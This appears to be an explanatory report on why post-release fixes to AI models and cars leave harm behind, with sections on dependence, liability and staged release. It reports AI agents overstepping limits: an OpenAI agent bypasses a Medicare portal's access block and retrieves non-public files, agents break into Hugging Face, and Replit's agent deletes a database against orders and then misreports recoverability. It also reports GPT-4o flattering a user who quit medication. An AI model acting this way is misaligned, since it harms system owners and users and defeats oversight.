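A regulator may also find that the model causing trouble was never on its market. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said that the act also applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Even if the courts accept that reading, the power to withdraw or recall a model would have been of little use against those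 agents. OpenAI was running them for its own purposes, so the Commission would have needed to stop the test.

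## Harm and dependence that remain after a fix

Even an immediate order to stop OpenAI's July test would have come too late to protect the systems its agents had already entered. Such harm needs separate repair, if repair is possible. Withdrawing a model that people rely on can also cause new harm.

### What a fix leaves behind

A software fix cannot undo physical injuries. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran off the end of a road in Florida and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla recalled Autopilot more than four years later. The recall may have prevented other crashes, but a recall only entitles owners to a remedy for the car, and injured people have to sue for compensation.

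Bad advice can keep causing harm after the model that gave it has been withdrawn. During the sycophancy fault of April 2025, a user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking their medication in favor of a spiritual journey, and the chatbot replied that it was proud of them, according to Ynetnews' *'We messed up': OpenAI panics over GPT-4o’s overly obedient behavior*. Some users were only testing the chatbot, but if this one had really stopped taking their medication, the rollback changed ChatGPT's later answers without getting them to start again.

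OpenAI moved quickly that week, but even a quick fix can leave a lot of harm behind when so many people use the product. If, hypothetically, one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had acted on a dangerous answer in those five days, 500 people would have done so. The developer is better placed than a carmaker to find the people affected, because it usually has the conversations and knows which version wrote each answer. It could put a correction in the affected chats. Searching chats for dangerous advice would raise privacy problems, but the developer could send a general notice to everyone who had used the faulty version without reading their chats.

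Text and code are harder to trace once users have copied them elsewhere. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, write 1,689 programs for situations where security mistakes are common. About 40% had vulnerabilities. A better version of the assistant writes safer code, but the old code stays in each product until its developers find it. By then, nobody may remember which lines the assistant wrote.

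A developer also cannot take back disclosed data. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a bug was showing some users the titles of other people's conversations. The same bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. Shutting down the service stopped the leak, and OpenAI could warn the subscribers, but it could not undo any disclosure that had already happened.

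Agents can also cause lasting harm by changing other people's systems, because fixing the model doesn't reverse those changes. In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. It then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be recovered. The customer restored the data from an earlier copy of the database.

### The Medicare statistics portal

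On June 18, 2026 (early on June 19 in Canberra), an internal OpenAI agent with fewer safeguards than the company's public models was researching spending on medicine in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The portal blocked its access to some information, but the agent got around the block and retrieved non-public files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which takes its timeline from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

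The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, deleted data or kept a way back in. The information involved consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

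The damage was small, but it took nearly three months for the agency that could repair the portal to confirm that it needed repair.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
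| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It took 29 days to write to the Australian government, and it used an address meant for security tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay, but he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

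A later change to the model could make its successors more likely to accept a refusal, but it would not fix the vulnerability in the portal, which other attackers might have found during those 88 days. OpenAI could not patch a government server, so the most useful thing it could do for Services Australia was to tell it about the vulnerability. OpenAI could have done that before it knew how to improve the model.

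OpenAI also could not usefully return the files. It could delete its copies, but the government would have to trust that it had done so. If the agent was in a training run, the weights might also retain traces of what it had read, which would be harder to remove than the files themselves. This would matter a great deal for medical records, though it hardly matters for aggregate statistics.

Services Australia had to do the repairs, and the minister responsible asked for the data to be moved to a newer platform. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and gets an alert if one uses the internet unexpectedly. He said this had let OpenAI notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).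 If so, that is much faster than the earlier 83 days.

OpenAI will probably not face a penalty for the breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australian police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. On November 10, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including a deadline for reporting AI breaches and work on a possible offense of failing to prevent them. Until Parliament acts, companies can decide whether to report breaches, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

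### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

Dependence also limits a fix, because taking the product away harms the people who rely on it. A faster and more thorough withdrawal can make that harm worse.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without a notice period. Old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, explains that one purpose of GPT-5 was to spare people a confusing menu of models. OpenAI did not call the removal a safety measure, but it had written days earlier that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. For users who showed such signs, the replacement worked somewhat like a recall, but without a recall notice.

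Many users were furious at losing GPT-4o. One wrote on Reddit that it "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety and depression. The post got 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that users had also treated the lost models as therapists, friends and romantic partners. Others had used GPT-4o for fiction or role-play and complained that GPT-5 wrote differently.

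Altman relented the next day. By August 12, all paying users could select GPT-4o again, and he promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired it. Free users did not get it back, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work had been "a mistake", as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. He was also uneasy about the strength of some people's attachment.

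On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users a final 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and the help with creative work that people had missed, that retiring old models let it focus on the ones most people used, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage probably understates the demand. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o. If OpenAI counted all its users, and about one in twenty paid, the share among those who had the choice was

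$$\frac{0.1\%}{5\%} = 2\%$$

This is still a small minority, but OpenAI had also made GPT-4o something people had to pay for and select.

Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their customized chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Just before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some individuals were trying to rebuild the model. The pinned version from November 2024 is still available through the API, but it differs slightly from the model that ChatGPT users lost.

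### How attached people become

In February 2023 the AI companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, creating something close to a natural experiment. In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that many users felt their companion was no longer the same individual, and that those who did were more likely to mourn it and to value the "new" one less. Replika soon restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

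Huiqian Lai analyzed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found two kinds of dependence. Some people had built their work around the model, and others had a relationship with it. Being given no choice turned many individual complaints into a collective protest. Posts from a protest overrepresent the people who minded most, so they can show what the loss was like but not how common it was.

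OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that comes to about 1.2 million people. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own definition and automated detection. It also covers attachment to ChatGPT generally, so many of these people may have been content with whichever model answered.

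It is less clear whether attachment harms people while the model is still available. In an early study, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. None of this research measured whether people's health improved or worsened after a developer withdrew a model, which is what a developer would most need to know.

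### Businesses that lose a model

A business can depend on a model as heavily as someone who confides in a chatbot every night, but the business can usually prepare for a change. It can save a few hundred typical requests, run them on the replacement, and see what breaks, while the person has no comparable test. The business can also keep a second supplier ready.

Businesses also get longer notice. OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized ones, though previews may get as little as two weeks. However, on October 14, 2026, it announced that the remaining pinned text versions of GPT-4o would shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027, and gave no reason for the shorter notice.

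Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4o have a tighter deadline. From January 6 they can no longer train new variants on OpenAI's self-serve platform, and their existing ones shut down along with the base model on January 14. A customer that tests the replacement over the holidays and finds it inadequate may have no time left to fine-tune another. Some developers may be able to keep an old model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity, if they can afford it.

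The notice periods do not apply if safety or compliance requires faster action, so businesses get the least warning in the situations recalls are meant for. Legion, the legal technology company that sued over the Fable 5 suspension, lost access to its model the same evening the government's letter arrived.

### Letting users keep a version

The best argument for letting people keep an old version is that they know best what it does for them. A developer that measures quality by coding tests may remove something valuable without noticing, as OpenAI evidently did. Sudden removal can also hurt people who are already struggling. Willison cites technology ethics professor Casey Fiesler on the dilemma that a chatbot should be more careful with personal advice, but someone who already relies on it may suffer if that help disappears without warning.

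The people who most want to keep a sycophantic model may be the people it harms most. A person whose delusion a chatbot has encouraged is unlikely to choose a version that questions it, whereas a car owner who refuses a steering repair is not particularly attached to the fault. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that GPT-4o, to which people had grown attached, was known for its people-pleasing style, so OpenAI could not easily remove that style and keep the model they were attached to.

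Old versions also cost money. They occupy chips that could serve other users, and the developer has to keep testing its safeguards on each one.

OpenAI tried a compromise in September 2025, when it began routing individual messages on sensitive or emotional subjects from GPT-4o to a newer model. Users could keep GPT-4o for most purposes and get more careful answers when they seemed distressed. Many objected that OpenAI was switching models mid-conversation, often over nothing serious. The approach also depends on the router recognizing distress, which people do not always express plainly.

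Keeping a model available for a limited period, with the known fault explained and extra safeguards in place, seems reasonable if the model is merely irritating or out of date. It is much harder to justify if the model encourages people to stop taking medication. How long the model has been available also matters. HH was available for less than a week, so hardly anyone can have come to depend on it, but GPT-4o had been available for 15 months when OpenAI first took it away.

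### Who pays for the earlier harm

A company can fix its product and still owe compensation to people the product has already hurt. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the 2019 crash that killed Benavides Leon. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Carmakers sometimes pay without a trial. After General Motors recalled cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014, a fund it set up paid about $595 million for 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

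The lawsuits over GPT-4o were at a much earlier stage at the start of 2026. In the best-known case, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but no one ended the conversations. OpenAI denies liability, saying that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

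Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, the GPT-4o update it later withdrew. The rollback could not have helped him, and the case is about how GPT-4o behaved before that update.

Seven more lawsuits followed in California that November. Four concern suicides, and in the other three the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT drew them into delusions or psychological crises. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. No court had tested any of these allegations at trial by early 2026.

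The plaintiffs have to show that the chatbot helped cause the harm, which is difficult when the person was already unwell. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. That is enough to take the claims seriously, but it does not establish that the chatbot contributed to the harm in any individual case.

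Plaintiffs also have to show that product liability law applies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot characters, over her son's suicide. The company and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026, so no appeals court will review that ruling.

OpenAI's later improvements could help the plaintiffs. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove that a company was negligent, because this could discourage companies from making repairs. But California's Supreme Court decided in 1974, in *Ault v. International Harvester*, that the state's version of this rule does not cover strict product liability claims, which do not require negligence. A jury might therefore hear that GPT-5 validated users less, as evidence that a safer design was possible.

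In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Unlike the 1985 directive, it clearly covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless. Damage can include a medically recognized injury to psychological health.

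Several of its rules bear directly on remote fixes:

- A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It cannot use this defense if the defect came from an update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.
- A court may consider a recall when it decides whether a product was defective, but the recall does not create a presumption that it was. A better version released later does not by itself make the old one defective either.
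- If a developer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. For a hosted model, most of that evidence is on the developer's servers.

The first rule exposes developers to liability because they control the model on their servers. A carmaker could once argue that its responsibility for a design ended when the car left the factory, but a developer that can change its model every day can't argue that its responsibility ended at release.

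The new directive won't cover harm that GPT-4o did in Europe in 2025, because it applies only to products put on the market later. Bad advice may be a difficult case even for newer models. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not liable under the old directive for a health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, because the inaccurate advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. The new directive doesn't treat information as a product either. A developer will probably argue that a chatbot's answer is information, and an injured user will reply that the defect is in the software that wrote it. European courts have not yet settled the question.

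Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses. A European business in Legion's position, or a government agency with a broken portal, would have to rely on its contract or on other national law. Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI for the research its agent was doing.

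## Whether the ability to fix later justifies earlier release

A company that can correct its product after release has less reason to hold it back for more testing. Some developers defend earlier release because people get the benefits sooner and real use exposes faults that tests would have missed. Some car safety researchers reply that earlier release makes the public do the testing.

### The case for releasing now

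The argument has four premises:

1. Use reveals faults that tests miss.
2. The developer will notice those faults soon.
3. It can then deliver a fix quickly to every copy.
4. The harm in the meantime will be tolerable.

If all four are true, more testing delays the benefits without preventing much harm, so the developer should release now and correct later.

There is good evidence that tests miss problems. "Our evals won't catch everything," OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o rollback, and said real-world use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone. Developers also can't easily write tests for uses that don't exist yet. For example, OpenAI had seen people turn to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which was much less common a year earlier.

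Carmakers have a similar problem with the number of software versions on the road. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) notes that frequent updates produce more software configurations than engineers can analyze by hand. A car with ten control units, each running any of three versions, has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible combinations. The paper proposes using earlier test results to choose which tests to repeat after an update, which reduces the amount of testing but does not make it complete. Elon Musk gave a similar explanation when Tesla withdrew Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3 in October 2021. Cluley quotes him as writing that it was "impossible to test all hardware configs in all conditions with internal QA".

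The most persuasive version of the argument is the case for gradual release. OpenAI has argued since 2023 that a series of modest releases is safer than building a far more capable system in private and releasing it all at once. The developer learns from each release, and everyone else has time to adapt. If developers hold models back for longer, the same faults might just turn up later, in a more powerful system.

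Another argument for releasing self-driving cars earlier is that it could save lives. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND calculated in 2017 that introducing these cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. This assumes that the cars are already safer. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on self-driving safety, told Congress in 2023 that no independently vetted data showed that automated driving improved safety. Waymo has since reported that its cars had far fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had, though this is the company's own analysis.

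OpenAI applies the argument only to some risks. It says it tests extensively before launch for the severe risks it tracks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It relies on real-world use to find "more subtle or emerging issues".

### Testing on the public

In *OTA updates won't save buggy autonomous vehicle software* (2022), Koopman objects that easy updates create a moral hazard, because a company may not spend much time on quality if it knows it can send another update. He quotes Florian Rohde, a former validation manager at Tesla, who described a mindset that "you can fix fast so you can take a higher risk".

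Koopman thinks this has worked so far because human drivers compensate for bad software. One of his examples is a recall of cars that could display "drive" but engage reverse for 1.5 seconds. A person who notices the car going backward stops accelerating, but a computer driver that has learned that the car always moves in the direction shown might keep accelerating. A low injury count from hurried updates to ordinary cars is therefore weak evidence that driverless cars could safely use the same approach. Chatbots and agents differ in a similar way. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but nobody was checking each step when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare statistics portal.

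In a 2023 interview reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised NHTSA on safety, asked how anyone can ensure that an over-the-air update to a safety-critical system fixes the problem without adding a new one. "We don't know how to do that," she said. NHTSA's recall queries into Tesla's and Waymo's remedies suggest that she was right to worry. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) points to the Boeing 737 MAX, where software meant to compensate for a hardware problem introduced a new one. It also rejects the idea that a safety defect is less serious because it is easy to fix.

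Tesla's customers chose to use Full Self-Driving Beta, but Consumer Reports notes that the pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers around them did not consent to its use. Jake Fisher, who runs car testing at Consumer Reports, said that buyers were "simply paying to be test engineers".

Tesla owners who tested its self-driving software were poorly informed. When Tesla switched off automatic emergency braking on some cars during the October 2021 fault, it did not tell the owners, who found out by scrolling through menus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s handling of braking bug in public self-driving test raises alarms* (2021). Other companies used trained drivers for such tests. Tesla had also required its testers to sign nondisclosure agreements, until NHTSA called these unacceptable because the agency relies on customers to report problems. A company can't justify early release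 by saying that users will find the faults if it also discourages them from talking about those faults.

Stanford CIS (2021) adds that beta releases and over-the-air updates blur the line between testing and deployment. It argues that Tesla was testing on California's roads without following the state's testing law. If so, Tesla had a tester's freedom and customers who expected faults, but did not meet a tester's legal duties.

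The best reply to these objections is that slow repairs also kill people. Security researchers at Cambridge, writing on their blog Light Blue Touchpaper, look forward to a time when engineers can make cars safer as they learn from accidents, without spending billions on a recall. If a regulator required months of extra testing for every update, people would keep driving cars with known faults during those months.

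Suppose an update would prevent two crashes a week, and four more weeks of testing would reduce the chance of a serious new fault from 10% to 2%. Waiting costs eight crashes. Releasing now adds eight percentage points to the chance of the fault, so it is better only if the fault would cause fewer than

$$\frac{8}{0.08} = 100 \text{ crashes}$$

before the maker withdrew the update. A maker that can withdraw it within hours is more likely to stay below that number. So the ability to fix later can justify releasing a safety repair sooner.

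The ability to fix a product later is a much weaker reason to release a new feature early than to release a safety fix early, because delaying a feature sacrifices only convenience and revenue. Nobody would have been in danger if OpenAI had spent another two weeks on its April 2025 update.

In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), Koopman predicts that constant over-the-air changes will overwhelm regulators who manage safety through recalls. He wants the government to require carmakers to follow their own industry's safety standards, as aviation and other life-critical industries do. Companies could still correct faults quickly, but they would have to do the basic safety engineering before release.

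The Cambridge researchers worry instead about how long companies will keep providing fixes. They ask who will patch a 2020 car in 2040, given that the industry struggles to keep software patched for three years. A company that relies on later fixes when it releases a product ought to commit to providing them for as long as people use the product.

### Whether remote updates lead to more defects

*Sell First, Fix Later* gives some theoretical support to the concern about moral hazard. It models a software firm that can send a patch to one more customer at almost no cost. The firm has an incentive to release a buggier product early and patch it once the market is larger. But in the same model, a monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Early release can therefore benefit customers even when it is careless by ordinary standards.

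*Patching the Cloud* extends this kind of model to hosted software, which the vendor runs itself, bearing more of the cost of defects. In the model, the vendor releases earlier, with more defects, and patches a smaller proportion of them, even though the higher cost might be expected to make it more careful. The lower rate of patching is a problem for the argument for earlier release, which assumes that the developer will fix defects after release.

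These are models of profit-seeking firms, not measurements. The available figures on real cars don't settle the matter:

- Reuters counted fewer recalls for Tesla than for the other carmakers it compared, according to InsideEVs. The count ran from January 2020 to February 2022, as Teslarati notes. But Tesla sold few models, and recall counts leave out any faults that a maker repaired without declaring a recall.
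- Software fixes account for more than 20% of US car recalls, according to a law firm's analysis reported by TechSpot. Cars also contain far more software than they used to, so this doesn't show that makers have become careless.
- Owners reported 204 problems per 100 vehicles in J.D. Power's 2026 dependability study, according to CBT News' *Vehicle dependability declines as software issues mount, JD Power finds*. This was two more than in 2025 and the most since a 2022 redesign of the study. JD Power's *Vehicle Software Updates Become More Routine, but Fall Short on Perceived Benefit* (2026) also found that owners saw little benefit in updates. These averages don't separate makers that rely on remote updates from those that don't.

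Nobody has shown whether makers with over-the-air updates release more defects. A good study would follow the same makers before and after they adopted remote updates and count the faults in each release, including the ones they fixed quietly. Most of the records needed for such a study belong to the makers.

### Counting exposure

A simple model helps to show how much a fast fix is worth. It multiplies the number of users by the time they spend with the fault:

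$$\text{exposure} = \text{users} \times (T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{repair}})$$

$T_{\text{detect}}$ is the time until the developer recognizes the fault, $T_{\text{decide}}$ the time until it commits to a remedy, and $T_{\text{repair}}$ the time until the remedy reaches users.

For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI took about three days to recognize the fault, another day to start the full rollback, and about one more to complete it. With 500 million weekly users, that gives

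$$500 \text{ million} \times (3 + 1 + 1) \text{ days} = 2.5 \text{ billion user-days}$$

This total is an upper limit, because most people don't use ChatGPT every day and both the update and the rollback spread gradually. An instant rollback would have reduced the total by only a fifth. If OpenAI had acted on its testers' doubts before the release, no one would have been exposed.

The Autopilot recall was much slower, but most of the delay again came before the repair. NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021 (Fortune, 2021), and Tesla filed the recall 28 months later, in December 2023. About 90% of the cars had the update by the end of March 2024, less than four months after the filing. The 28 months exclude most of the detection time, since Tesla had introduced Autopilot in 2015.

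Tesla's fleet grew from about 765,000 cars to just over two million during the investigation. At an average of 1.4 million cars, the fleet spent about 39 million car-months on the old software between the opening of the investigation and the recall. Based on Tesla's quarterly counts, and assuming steady installation between reports, it spent about 5 million more from the recall to the end of 2025. Over that same later period, a workshop recall that reached the usual 61% of cars by its fifth quarter and then stalled would have left about 29 million car-months on the old software.

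By this estimate, software delivery avoided some 24 million car-months of exposure, which is a large benefit if the update works. But it shortened only the time needed to deliver the fix. Tesla could send the update to two million cars as soon as it was ready, after more than two years of investigation.

Remote access can help with the earlier terms too, though less reliably. Connected products send back data that may reveal a fault if someone looks for it. A cheap remedy may make a company less reluctant to act. Neither the data nor the cheap remedy helps much when the company disputes that there is a defect, as Tesla did.

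### Where one use is enough

The model treats one day of use by 500 million people as equal to 500 million days of use by one person. That is reasonable for a fault that does a little harm each time, such as flattery, but not for one that can cause an irreversible disaster in a single use.

Suppose that one conversation in 100 million leads to such a disaster, and that people have 500 million conversations on the first day. The chance of at least one disaster that day is

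$$1 - (1 - 10^{-8})^{5 \times 10^8} \approx 99.3\%$$

A developer that detected the fault and rolled back the model within 24 hours would almost certainly be too late. Attackers make this worse because they look for dangerous weaknesses deliberately, and they may find one in the first hour and need it only once. Similarly, if a dangerous model's weights are published, one download is enough.

For faults like these, the harm done before a fix arrives is not tolerable, even if the fix comes quickly. OpenAI's policy of testing for severe risks before launch therefore makes sense. But such tests can miss problems, as people got around some of Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release. The developer can still limit who gets the model first, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners.

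Car crashes are a less clear case. A death is irreversible, but societies accept some risk of crashes in return for the use of cars. Koopman warns that a bad update sent to millions of cars could cause many crashes in a single day if the defect affects a common driving situation.

### When the update is the fault

A channel that delivers fixes to everyone can also spread a fault just as widely. The best-known example comes from CrowdStrike, a security company whose software monitors customers' computers for attacks. The company frequently sends those computers small configuration files to keep up with new attack methods.

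At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty file. A checking program should have rejected it but also had a bug, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The file made CrowdStrike's software read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it. By then the file had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into a cycle of crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

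CrowdStrike detected the problem, decided to withdraw the file and withdrew it about as fast as anyone could hope. But a computer had to stay on long enough to download the corrected file, and many crashed first. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) advised customers to restart, preferably with a network cable so that the computer would connect faster. If that failed, someone had to start the machine in a special recovery mode, find the bad file and delete it. Computers with encrypted disks might also need a recovery key. If half of the 8 million computers needed a technician for 15 minutes each, that work alone would have taken a million hours.

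According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of the Windows machines were back online by July 24, and about 99% by July 29. Recovery was practically complete by then, because the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update in 78 minutes, but recovery took about ten days because the remote fix depended on the machines that the update had disabled.

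Jeep had a smaller but more dangerous failure after it updated the infotainment system of its plug-in hybrids on Friday, October 10, 2025. Some Wrangler owners lost power while driving, and others could not use their cars at all, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*. The update could disrupt communication between the car's wireless module and the processor that controls the hybrid system, causing the processor to reset.

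NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) includes a chronology from the manufacturer, FCA US. The company received its first reports on the day of the update. On October 14, NHTSA called FCA about more than 200 complaints it had received, and FCA's safety office opened an investigation the same day. Two days later, the company decided that 24,238 Wranglers had a safety defect. It knew of no crashes or injuries.

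FCA had already stopped the power losses with a change on its own servers, an interim measure while the final remedy was under development. In its letter to owners, reproduced in FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025), FCA did not mention the interim measure. It said no remedy was available yet and invited owners to sign up for news of "remedy parts".

Remote control clearly helped to limit the damage here, but a remote update had also caused it. Koopman had warned about this kind of mixture three years earlier in *Shiny vs. Critical Software*, arguing that carmakers should keep entertainment software, where customers forgive some faults, separate from the software that controls the car. A control unit that could go back to its old software after a failed start would not necessarily have helped, because the Jeep fault could appear after the car had driven off.

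### Releasing in stages

Releasing an update to a small group first reduces exposure by limiting how many users have it, rather than how long they have it. If OpenAI had given the April update to only 1% of its users for the same five days, the exposure would have been at most 25 million user-days instead of 2.5 billion.

CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages. It installed each new version on its own machines first, then on those of early adopters, and other customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it didn't stage its configuration files, and customers couldn't delay them. After the outage, it promised to stage these files too and give customers more control over them. If it had staged the faulty file, the Windows crashes would have been obvious on the first thousand computers, and the other 8 million would have kept working.

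Less obvious faults are harder to catch this way, especially in small fleets. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a 1% stage of ChatGPT's 500 million users would include about 500 people who have it. For the 24,238 Jeeps, 1% is 242 cars, and the chance that even one of them has such a fault is

$$1 - 0.9999^{242} \approx 2.4\%$$

The actual Jeep fault was much more common. At the complaint rate seen in the full release, a stage of 242 cars would still have led to only about two complaints to NHTSA by October 14. FCA could easily have missed those unless the cars reported processor resets automatically.

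The developer also has to wait long enough and check for the right problem. OpenAI's A/B test of the April update was a small first stage, but it measured whether users liked the update, not whether it flattered them. A longer stage at 1% might still have helped, since a few million users would probably have been enough to prompt the complaints that appeared online.

When an update repairs something dangerous, staging it makes everyone outside the first group wait for the repair. CrowdStrike's configuration files were meant to respond quickly to new attacks, and a day's delay could leave customers open to one. US law may also rule out staging for car recalls, as the German industry association believes. Where the law permits it, a first stage lasting hours rather than weeks seems a sensible compromise, because it would catch the worst failures and delay the remedy very little.

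A developer that publishes a model's weights can release them in stages but can't roll them back. OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest, and looked for signs of misuse before publishing each larger one. It could have stopped at any point, but people could have kept using the versions they had already downloaded.
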